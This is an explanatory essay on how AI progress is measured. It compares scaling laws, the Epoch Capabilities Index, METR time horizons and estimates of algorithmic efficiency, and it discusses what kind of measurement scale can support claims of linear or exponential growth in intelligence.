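By a rough calculation from Hoffmann's scaling law, ten times the compute would let models manage tasks only about 1.4 times as long. The observed growth in task length was between 6-fold and 27-fold, so more pretraining compute is unlikely to account for most of it.

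Gains between individual models also differ widely from 20 points per tenfold increase in compute. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 1.4 times as much compute for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, which would add 3 points at that rate. Grok 4 scored 147.4, almost 9 points above Grok 3's 138.7.

Comparing models that one company trained at the same time with similar methods gives a better idea of what compute alone contributes. Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on roughly the same amount of text, so the version with 405 billion weights needed about 50 times as much compute as the one with 8 billion. It scored 12 points higher, or about 7 points per tenfold increase in compute. In the older Llama 2 family, the version with 70 billion weights used ten times as much compute as the one with 7 billion and scored 19 points higher. These comparisons are imprecise, because the 90 percent intervals for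 the two small models are 27 and 35 points wide. They suggest that more compute raises the index, but the gain from a tenfold increase could be well below 20 points or close to it.

### Linear on one measure, exponential on the other

The table shows five models for which both ECI scores and time horizons are available. The horizons come from METR's January 2026 estimates.

| Model | Released | ECI | Time horizon |
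|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.6 | 60 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 149.9 | 320 minutes |

From GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the ECI rose by 16 points and the horizon by 56 minutes. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5, the ECI rose by 8 points and the horizon by 154 minutes. The second step was half as large as the first on the ECI but almost three times as large in minutes.

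The two measures agree much better if we count doublings of the horizon. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the horizon doubled almost six times while the ECI rose 24 points, or about 4 points per doubling. At that rate, a steady rise of 14 points a year corresponds to three or four doublings a year, which is about what METR found. The match is looser for individual models. Opus 4.5 has the same ECI as GPT-5 but a horizon one and a half times as long, though the uncertainty in both horizons is larger than that difference.

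The formulas are also closely related, since both use an S-shaped curve to convert the gap between a model's ability and a task's difficulty into a chance of success or an expected score. Epoch AI plots ability directly. METR measures difficulty by the logarithm of human time and converts the result back into minutes, so a constant yearly gain in ability appears as a constant number of doublings per year. METR's horizons would look as straight as the ECI on a logarithmic axis. Epoch AI's results can also look exponential, because a 14-point gain on the ECI multiplies the odds of success by about 19 on ARC-AGI and by 3 on WeirdML.

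Conclusions about the returns to compute therefore depend on how capability is measured. The ECI rises 20 points for every tenfold increase in compute, which supports the view that returns are logarithmic, but time horizons for many of the same models support the view that capability grows faster than compute.

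## How much of the gain comes from better algorithms rather than more compute?

Better algorithms account for roughly half of the recent growth in language models' capabilities. By most estimates, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of three to six each year, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year up to 2025. The two contributions are hard to separate because some methods help only in large training runs and researchers need compute to find new methods.

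### Effective compute

To measure algorithmic progress, researchers choose a level of performance and find how much training compute a model needed to reach it in different years. If the most efficient model needed 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in one year and 10<sup>23</sup> two years later, methods became ten times as efficient over the two years, or about 3.2 times as efficient each year. "Methods" here means everything except the amount of compute, including model design, the training procedure and the choice of training text.

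Effective compute combines the two sources of progress:

effective compute = A × C,

where C is physical training compute and A is the efficiency of current methods relative to those of a starting year. If C grows fivefold a year and A threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold. After three years, C has grown 125-fold and A 27-fold, so a new model should perform like one trained with the old methods and 3,375 times the compute.

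Algorithms contribute 41 percent of this growth, measured in orders of magnitude. If efficiency instead grows sixfold a year, effective compute grows thirtyfold and algorithms contribute 53 percent.

### Why estimates range from 3 to 60 times a year

The figure of three times a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected over 200 results on two standard texts and found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months. They also concluded that growth in compute had contributed more to performance than better methods had.

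In the paper behind the ECI, Ho and colleagues separated the two contributions by first comparing models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way. They assumed that

S = k ln C + b,

where S is a model's capability score, k is the gain from compute and b is the quality of the methods. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The previous year's methods would therefore have needed e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about six, times as much compute to match the new ones.

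That result depends heavily on k. A lower k means that compute adds less, so better methods must explain more of the progress. The Llama 2 models have a k of 0.20, which implies that efficiency grows fourfold each year. For the Llama 3.1 models, k is 0.12 and the implied growth is twentyfold. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 gained so little from compute, and they trust that estimate less.

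The best score rose by 0.55 a year on the paper's scale, so better methods account for slightly more than half the rise. Converted to the ECI, the average k is about 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, less than half the 20 points one gets by crediting compute with all the progress.

Two other estimates use different measures of performance. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compared the growth of METR's time horizons with the growth that extra compute alone would explain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked for the models that had reached each capability level with the least training compute so far.

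| Study | Measure of performance | Period | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Prediction of two standard texts | 2012–2023 | 2.8 times | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 2019–2025 | 3.5 times | 2 to 37 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined benchmark score | to 2025 | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Combined benchmark score | 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | no figure |

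The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining. The other three are higher partly because they also include reinforcement learning and other later stages of training.

MIRI's figure is so much higher because it measures how quickly other developers catch up. Suppose the first company to reach a new level of capability uses far more compute than necessary. When a more careful developer reaches the same level a year later, the compute required seems to have fallen sharply, although much of the difference is the first company's waste. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post argued that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 were widely believed to be such cases, and that without them the estimate would be close to earlier ones. The high figure is still useful for predicting how soon a rival can match a leading model with much less compute, but it overstates how fast the best methods improve.

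Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He gave no yearly factor, but Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took under 10<sup>26</sup> operations supports his claim, especially since, according to backslashN, that total includes reinforcement learning. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov thought that Claude Opus 4.5 was probably one of those models. If so, it used at most five times as much compute as GPT-4. At 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, that would explain about 6 of the 24 points between them. Better methods would have to explain the other 18, which implies that efficiency grew at least fivefold a year. The calculation relies on Nesov's guess and an outside estimate of GPT-4's compute, but it agrees well with the sixfold figure.

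### What a fixed level of performance costs

Prices also give a view of algorithmic progress, though they reflect the cost of running a model more than the cost of training it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated what it cost to run models on standard tests between April 2024 and autumn 2025. It multiplied the lowest available price per token by the number of tokens each model used, because a reasoning model can be cheap per token but expensive per answer.

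They then estimated how fast the price of achieving a given score fell, counting only models that improved on earlier ones in price or score. The tests were GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition and SWE-bench Verified (software repairs).

| Test | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, after removing hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|
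| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times a year | 4.6 | 3.2 (1.5 to 6.8) |
| AIME | 11.7 times a year | 4.7 | 3.3 (1.4 to 7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times a year | no figure | no figure |

The second column of results covers only open-weight models, which removes most of the effect of profit margins. Anyone with suitable hardware can run these models and sell access to them, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of computing. The last column also divides by 1.43, the yearly improvement in hardware price-performance that Gundlach and colleagues assumed. They estimate algorithmic progress as the remaining gain, a factor of about three per year. Brackets show 90 percent confidence intervals.

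The agreement with the 2024 estimate for pretraining is encouraging, but the result depends on which models one includes. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware improvements alone should have produced. The rate also varied with the score, from 1.7-fold a year for the lowest to 31-fold for the highest.

The price of an answer can also fall when developers use more compute for training. A developer can train a small model on far more text than would be efficient, so that it matches a larger model and costs less to run. A fall in price therefore does not always mean that a model of the same quality takes less compute to produce.

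The cost of running a whole test stayed level or rose over the period because newer models were larger and wrote longer answers, so customers have not necessarily spent less.

### Methods that pay off only at large scale

The formula for effective compute assumes that a better method multiplies efficiency by the same factor at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), while trying to account for the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models, with up to 29 million weights, and replaced individual improvements with the older methods to see how much more compute each model then needed.

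Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, including the change to a new type of network, they made training only 7.9 times as efficient at the smallest scale. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

The exception was the change of network from the LSTM to the Transformer. The LSTM, the usual design before 2017, reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The Transformer lets the model use any earlier token directly. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly poor loss and 29 times as much to reach a better one. By extrapolating the two networks' curves of loss against compute, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer's advantage was about 77-fold for the training runs of 2017 and over 350-fold for those of 2023.

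Power laws explain why the advantage grows. Suppose that avoidable loss falls in proportion to C<sup>−p</sup> with the old method and C<sup>−q</sup> with the new one, and that q is larger. The old method's extra compute cost then grows in proportion to

C<sup>q/p − 1</sup>.

If q is a quarter larger than p, the advantage grows tenfold whenever compute grows 10,000-fold, even if nobody invents anything in the meantime.

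Using this method, Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023. Measured in orders of magnitude, 88 percent of it came from the Transformer and DeepMind's 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training text, both of which help more at larger scales. For a researcher still using only 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, methods improved perhaps 20-fold over a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law.

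The rate of progress also depends on which method the models are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same improvement, which doubles efficiency at every scale. The models' efficiency grows 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but shows no progress relative to ordinary Transformers because it is always exactly double theirs.

These conclusions extrapolate a long way from very small models, and a small error in the LSTM's curve would change the multipliers considerably. The experiments also left out changes in training text. Patel and Han (2026) included these in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, training models with each year's published methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient.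 Together, these gains amount to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, which again suggests slower progress at small scale.

Patel and Han think work on models mainly helped by making very large training runs possible, because older designs became unstable or ran out of memory. They do not conclude that this work mattered less. They also suspect that careful selection of text helps small models more than large ones, which have enough capacity to learn from poorer material.

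Much of the measured gain from algorithms therefore comes from algorithms and compute together. The compute of 2023 would have achieved far less without the Transformer, whose advantage would have been much smaller with less compute, so a percentage split cannot assign the gain to either cause alone.

The problem is much smaller over short periods than over a decade. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP one year and a better one with 3×10<sup>25</sup> the next. Its old methods would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. If the company tried the new methods at the old scale, it might find only a 2.5-fold gain, because the growth in compute inflated the first estimate.

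### How much compute it takes to find a better method

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. Many of the experiments used little compute. The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4×10<sup>19</sup> FLOP on one machine with eight chips, roughly 1/500,000 of the compute later used to train GPT-4. Nine of the 36 improvements required almost no compute, usually because they produced the same mathematical result more efficiently, though some of them needed many chips for testing.

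Barnett then asked how many of the improvements researchers could have found with strictly limited compute. Capping total compute at the amount used to train GPT-2, or hardware at eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of them. This suggests that a shortage of compute would slow the discovery of new methods but not stop it.

But the experiments are becoming more expensive. Compute per improvement grew 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper, if we exclude experiments that needed almost no computation. The published figures also leave out failed experiments and most of the later work needed to confirm that a method still helps in a large model. Confirmation matters for a method like the Transformer, whose advantage looks modest in small tests, because a researcher with little compute could invent such a method and discard it.

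At Anthropic, too, Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. 机器之心 explains that developers need it for experiments, generating artificial training text and reinforcement learning. Kaplan also thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a single training run. Such a developer would seem to depend very little on compute to anyone who looked only at its finished models.

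### What happens if compute grows more slowly?

If better methods come from research compute, a slowdown in compute also slows algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues turned this idea into a forecast of METR's time horizons. They started from two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A<sup>1−β</sup> E<sup>λ</sup>.

In the first, the horizon Y depends only on effective compute. The second describes how efficiency A improves. E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much increasing E helps, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find as methods get better.

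Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to E<sup>λ</sup>/A<sup>β</sup>. If experimental compute grows steadily, this ratio settles at a constant value, which requires A<sup>β</sup> to grow as fast as E<sup>λ</sup>. Efficiency then grows at λ/β times the rate of experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experimental compute grow at the same rate g, so the growth rate of the horizon is

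γ × (1 + λ/β) × g,

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1 percent and methods stay the same. Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model means that γ was constant. If it remains constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, because better methods can't make up for the missing compute.

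Whitfill and colleagues checked whether γ is constant using the Llama 3.1 models and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, each trained with similar methods at several sizes. They estimated γ at about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. That is twice the effect suggested by the fall in avoidable loss, but well below the sixfold increase in the horizon that accompanied each tenfold increase in compute between 2019 and 2025. Better methods would explain the rest. The fit was good over about four orders of magnitude, though the gains levelled off slightly for the largest models, and they inferred most of the horizons from other tests.

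The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its own spending on compute, in which growth slows after about 2028. At a 50 percent success rate, models would reach a horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed further because more of the progress towards them must come after the slowdown. Allowing for the levelling off lengthens the delays, for example from two years to seven for a one-week horizon at a 50 percent success rate.

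At the seven-month doubling time they used, GPT-5's horizon would have grown to a working week around the beginning of 2028, but the best models had reached it by November 2026. In their data, OpenAI's compute for training and research grew about as fast as its models' horizons, a little over threefold a year. By late 2026 the horizons METR measured were growing tenfold a year, but OpenAI's data centre capacity had only roughly tripled in 2025. METR had changed its tasks, so the comparison is rough, but horizons now seem to be growing faster than compute.

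The most important assumption is that experimental compute is the only input to research. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and tested a version that includes human researchers. In that version, if the number of researchers kept growing at its recent rate, halving the growth of compute would cut the growth of horizons by about 45 percent instead of 50. The assumption therefore makes little difference as long as people do the research, but AI systems that can do part of it could increase the supply of research labour much faster than a company can hire.

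Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>.

METR attributed 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half after accounting for the extra research compute a company would buy to make use of more productive researchers. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling the rate of progress with a fixed amount of compute takes about 3.5 times as much labour. A shortage of compute would then make progress harder but would not determine its rate, whereas it does in the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues.

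## Can growth in intelligence be called linear or exponential at all?

Growth in intelligence can be called linear or exponential only after someone has chosen a unit, and nobody has found a unit of intelligence that works as the degree does for temperature. Chess programs have improved linearly in rating points, which amounts to exponential growth in their odds of winning. The length of task that AI models can complete has grown exponentially, but whether task length measures intelligence is a separate question. A few comparisons, such as the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, don't depend on the unit.

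### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An ordinal scale only puts things in order. A person who dips a hand into two baths can tell which is hotter but not by how much. On an interval scale, equal differences in number represent equal differences in the thing measured. Celsius is an interval scale, because a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as one from 20 to 30. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so multiples are meaningful. Kelvin is a ratio scale, because it starts from the lowest possible temperature.

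The percentage by which a temperature rises depends on where the scale has its zero. Warming a room from 10 °C to 20 °C doubles the Celsius reading, while the Fahrenheit reading rises by 36 percent (from 50 to 68) and the kelvin reading by less than 4 percent (from 283 to 293). But a room that warms steadily in one of these units warms steadily in all three.

| Scale | What one can change without losing information | Example of a claim it supports |
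|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | All the numbers, if their order stays the same | The new model is better than the old one |
| Interval | The zero and the size of the unit | Progress was steady, or sped up |
| Ratio | The size of the unit | Capability doubled, or grew 30 percent a year |

A claim that intelligence grows linearly therefore needs an interval scale, and a claim that it grows by some percentage a year needs a ratio scale. Two predictions of superintelligence that Thorstad quotes differ in the same way. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel describe a machine two to three orders of magnitude above human level, which is meaningful only on a ratio scale. The philosopher David Chalmers considers a machine that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse, which only requires comparing two gaps.

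### One chess record, three curves

Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs gained 242 Elo points with each tenfold increase in compute. A player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score a share

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>)

of the points, with a draw counting as half. Dividing this share by the opponent's share gives odds of 10<sup>d/400</sup> to 1. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, an essay on measures of AI progress, explains that one can therefore convert any rating R into a strength of 10<sup>R/400</sup>. Doubling a player's strength doubles the odds against every opponent, and a player with zero strength would always lose. Strength is thus a ratio scale, although Elo ratings are not.

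A gain of 242 points multiplies strength by 10<sup>242/400</sup>, or about 4. Strength therefore grows in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.6.

| Compute | Rating gain | Strength | Expected score against the original program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 242 | 4 | 80% |
| 100 | 484 | 16 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 726 | 65 | 98.5% |
| 10,000 | 968 | 263 | 99.6% |

All three measures describe the same games, but they change differently when compute grows exponentially over time. The rating rises linearly, strength grows exponentially, and the expected score levels off just below 100 percent. Chess programs gained 37.6 Elo a year over the period that Thompson and colleagues studied, so their strength grew 24 percent a year and doubled about every three years.

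Thorstad cites this record as a case of exponential growth in computing producing only linear growth in performance. He invites anyone who objects to his measures to propose others that show consistent exponential increases, and writes that nobody has offered a plausible one. But the odds of winning are such a measure, and they come from the same data. The growth therefore looks linear partly because of the Elo scale, which its designers made logarithmic so that a given difference in rating would always mean the same chance of winning.

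Returns to compute still diminish in chess after the change of unit. A power of 0.6 means that doubling the compute makes a chess program only about 1.5 times as strong. But in Jones's experiments with the board game Hex, strength grew roughly in proportion to compute. A network with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games, which is odds of 2 to 1.

Lewis doubts that strength fully captures what people mean by being good at chess. The best programs would not lose to a human in millions of games, but few people would call them millions of times better. Their reliability comes largely from never making clear mistakes, which is only one part of playing well. The same advantage in skill can also produce different odds of winning in different sports, since the stronger player wins more consistently at tennis than the stronger team does at football.

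### From a score to an ability

Lewis argues that measuring ability takes two steps. A test result has to represent how well someone handles a type of question, and that skill has to represent the ability people care about. If both steps are imprecise, the results usually still rank people correctly, but they don't show how much their abilities differ. A person who gets six of ten questions right on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but hardly 50 percent better.

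Sprinting ability is proportional to running speed, which is easy to measure. Someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional, and a sprinter twice as good as Usain Bolt would take about 5 seconds. Nobody can say what a footballer twice as good as Zinedine Zidane would do, because running speed helps a footballer but footballing ability isn't proportional to it.

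Scores on AI benchmarks have the same problem, because the value of a further ten percentage points depends on the use. An autopilot is useless until it is right almost every time, so nearly all its value comes from the last fraction of a percent. A system that attempts scientific discoveries would be very valuable even if it usually failed. Converting scores into odds doesn't solve this. The two people who took the mathematics test have odds of 3 to 2 and 2 to 3 of answering a question correctly, so one has 2.25 times the other's odds. That is no more believable as a ratio of mathematical ability than 1.5, the ratio of their scores.

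Pachocki proposes comparing developers by pretraining loss, which has a natural unit and doesn't depend on anyone's choice of questions. Lewis compares loss with reaction time and vocabulary, which psychologists can measure exactly but which are only loosely related to intelligence. Learning 1,000 new words is a much larger advance for someone who knows 2,000 than for someone who knows 30,000.

OpenAI's figures show that the size of a drop in loss reveals little about the change in what models can do. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The second drop is about twice the first, but nobody could have inferred from this that it would take models from school mathematics to research. OpenAI expects further "transformative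 capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. It uses loss here to mark thresholds, without claiming that equal drops are equal gains.

### How the ECI gets its units

The zero and unit of the Epoch Capabilities Index are arbitrary. Lewis notes that an early version scored GPT-5 at 2.7 and the current one scores it at 150, so a percentage rise in the index means nothing. An interval scale can have an arbitrary zero and unit, but equal differences on the scale must represent equal differences in the thing measured. In this index, the differences between scores depend on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses to convert benchmark scores into capability.

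On the S-curve, going from 85 to 95 percent on a benchmark takes three times as large a gain in capability as going from 50 to 60 percent. A straight line that stops at 0 and 100 percent makes the two gains equal. Ho and colleagues tried such a line, and according to Lewis it explained about 87 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 86 percent for the S-curve. The data therefore can't show which of the two gives the right sizes for gains in capability.

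Chess rating systems originally used a bell curve to model players' performances, but switched to the S-curve because it better predicted how often weaker players beat stronger ones. AI benchmark scores are too noisy near 0 and 100 percent for a similar test of which curve fits better.

Lewis considers the choice of curve a minor problem, since any reasonable one would leave the broad trend much the same. He is more worried about the benchmarks. When scores rise quickly, either the models are improving fast or the benchmarks have become more sensitive to small improvements. The ECI calculation can separate these explanations only by assuming that all benchmarks follow the same curve, differing only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, it can only rank the models.

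Researchers could instead use only benchmarks with equally steep curves. The index would then be a true interval scale of the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, but Lewis considers that the wrong thing to measure.

These objections are older than AI benchmarks. On traditional IQ tests, testers rank people by score and then fit the ranks to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because the testers chose that curve. The psychologist Joel Michell objects that psychometricians, who measure mental traits, assume that those traits are quantities and build the assumption into their models.

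Lewis recounts one of Michell's arguments, about a test in which everyone above a certain ability answers a given question correctly and everyone below it fails. Such questions would rank people perfectly but would not show how far apart they are. The intervals in a real test come from people's inconsistency on questions near the limit of their ability, and it is strange for an interval scale to disappear as the questions become more precise. Lewis's partial reply is that a chance of success rising smoothly with ability carries more information than a pass or fail, but this helps only if the inconsistency reflects ability and not random error.

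Nobody has an independent measure of capability to check the ECI's intervals against, but they can be compared with people's impressions. Many people found the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 more impressive than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But in Ho and colleagues' statistical model, the later step was possibly twice as large as the earlier one, and in minutes of time horizon it was about 30 times as large. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made progress feel more gradual, or that their estimates for the oldest models are unreliable because the data are sparse. Lewis argues that the intervals come from the statistical model's assumptions, so there was never a reason to expect them to match people's impressions.

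### Minutes as a unit of ability

METR's time horizons have a true zero and a familiar unit. Lewis uses two versions of Anthropic's Claude to test how well they measure ability. By his figures, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6, released a few months later, had one of 719. (METR's January figure for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes. The difference may be due to a March 2026 correction to the calculations, listed in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.) If ability were proportional to minutes, the 426-minute gain between these versions would exceed all progress in AI from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

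Lewis concedes that this may be a "cheap shot". The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, and for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the same step is only 40 percent as large as all earlier progress. But by both measures, the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 was also larger than all the progress before it. Anything that keeps doubling follows this pattern, since each doubling adds as much as all the earlier ones together.

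This is also true of transistor counts, where nobody finds it absurd. The example is therefore good evidence that people don't think of ability as proportional to minutes, but it is not evidence against the exponential growth of task length.

Lewis explains that growth by arguing that the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty. Research on test-taking has found that completion times vary more by multiples than by fixed amounts, and that a less able person takes longer by a roughly constant multiple. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it hired when both did tasks taken from METR's code, though the engineers also knew the code better. A task's length depends on who does it, so a task that takes one group two hours might take another group one hour or four.

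If each equal step in difficulty multiplies the time a task takes people by the same factor, then each doubling of the time horizon is an equal step in ability, and steady doubling is linear progress. The share of METR's tasks that models complete fits this reading, since it rises by about six percentage points with each doubling.

One can also keep the exponential reading and apply it to people, in which case a child who progresses from multiplication tables to a doctorate in mathematics has improved by many orders of magnitude. But on that scale, a machine 1,000 times as good as the average person might still be worse than an expert. A forecaster therefore cannot use minutes to measure growth and then assume that "a thousand times human level" would mean godlike powers. Thorstad similarly argues that anyone who says computers have become 33 million times more intelligent in 50 years must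 define intelligence so that the claim is true, and then explain why intelligence in that sense would bring a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent machines.

### Did newer tests cause the acceleration of 2024?

The ECI and METR's time horizons both began to rise faster in 2024. Lewis suggests that changes in the tests may explain part of this. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have curves about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones, and many of them test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of the reasoning models that appeared that year. Adding many such tests may have tilted the index towards these skills. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallow curve, showed no acceleration.

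METR's tasks are similarly divided. Roughly the easiest quarter are short, single actions, and most of the rest are longer projects. A long project resembles a chain of short actions that must all succeed, which magnifies small differences between models. Measured progress accelerated around the time models had mastered the short actions and began to improve on the projects.

A smooth change of scale could not produce this effect. A smooth formula for converting one measure into another multiplies the speeds just before and just after a sudden change by the same factor, so if speed abruptly doubles on one scale, it also doubles on the other. A change of scale can remove the 2024 acceleration only if the scale itself has a bend at that point. Lewis proposes that both measures have such a bend, because each joins older tests to newer ones that distinguish more sharply between levels of ability.

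He calls the evidence far from conclusive, since the newer benchmarks could be steeper without distorting the index. A comparison between companies also counts against distortion. In November 2026 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, that only OpenAI's models show the acceleration of 2024. Anthropic's scores did not begin to rise about twice as fast until late 2025. If the scale were distorted at certain scores, both companies' models should have appeared to speed up when they reached them. An index weighted towards reasoning tests would favour whichever company trained reasoning models first, but Anthropic had one by February 2025, months before its acceleration. nostalgebraist suspects that each company sped up when it began large-scale reinforcement learning, which would make both accelerations real.

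The same reasoning applies to the loss curve of 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that OpenAI's loss suddenly began to fall seven times as fast as before. But according to Techkoll, neither the ECI nor the MCI, another capability measure, departed from its trend. No smooth conversion between the scales can reconcile these results. Either the loss and the indexes measure different things, or at least one of them is flawed.

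### Task length, money and forecasts

METR has good reasons to count minutes even if they aren't units of intelligence. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a model that can do longer tasks can take over larger pieces of work. METR also counts only tasks that can't easily be split. A long debugging job needs sustained effort because each fix reveals a new problem, but a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are just a one-hour task repeated.

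METR's method did not guarantee exponential growth either. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The choice of curve affects forecasts. The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5. A straight line through these two points gives about 5.5 hours for November 2026, and an exponential curve gives about 32 hours. METR then found that the best models could complete tasks of about a working week. Although METR had changed its tasks by then, the exponential forecast was clearly closer. A scale on which past progress is regular can help predict progress even if its units are not equal steps in ability.

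Epoch AI makes the stronger claim that the scale of its index, the ECI, is linear, and that a 10-point rise should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on it. It says other things, such as time horizons, need not be linear in ECI points. This reasonably explains how Epoch AI intends people to read the scale, but "impressive" is a judgement, and the example of GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 suggests that the index doesn't reliably match that judgement. Epoch AI's defence is more convincing for large changes in trend, which most plausible versions of the index would also show.

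Measuring progress in money avoids part of the problem, because what customers will pay for a better model shows what it is worth to them, though not how much more capable it is. Lewis considers economic indicators the least bad summary of AI progress for this reason. Task length is a poor substitute for these indicators. While the length of tasks that models could complete rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, METR first found that AI tools slowed software engineers by about 20 percent and later found, with many caveats, a speedup of about 20 percent.

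Economic measures conflict as well. AI companies' revenue and investment have been growing roughly exponentially, but Lewis finds any effect on employment hard to detect. A commenter on *General capability* agreed that revenue is a good measure, but noted that at the current growth rate Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world economy's output in about three years. The exponential growth in revenue is real, but it plainly cannot continue at this rate.

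### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the tasks differ from that experience. He designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, the original version of the ARC-AGI puzzles, to test intelligence in this sense. The definition separates intelligence from skill, and Thorstad mentions it as one way to make claims about intelligence measurable.

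On this definition, a rising benchmark score may not show any growth in intelligence. Training the same kind of model on ten times as much text produces a more skilled model, but if it still needs as many examples to learn something new, it is no more intelligent. The straight lines and exponential curves of chess ratings, the ECI and time horizons all describe growth in skill.

Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency still has a problem of units, because dividing skill by experience requires a way to measure how much skill one performance represents compared with another. One solution is to fix the level of skill and count the experience needed to reach it. If one system needs 1,000 games to reach a certain rating and another needs 2,000, the first learns twice as efficiently up to that level. The first may lose this advantage at a higher level, so a general score still depends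 on how one weights levels and tasks.

### Comparisons that need no unit of intelligence

Changing the scale never changes the order of the models. If one model does better than another on every task, it is better by any reasonable measure. The order is uncertain only when measures disagree, as they do for GPT-4.5, which has a lower loss than o3 but a lower capability score. Some gaps between models also rank the same way on any scale. If GPT-5 is better than GPT-4 and GPT-4 is better than GPT-3, the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-5 is larger than either of the gaps within it. People can often rank other gaps too, if their sizes are very different. Lewis gives the example of democracy, where the gap between the United States and North Korea is obviously larger than the one between Iceland and the United States, although democracy has no unit.

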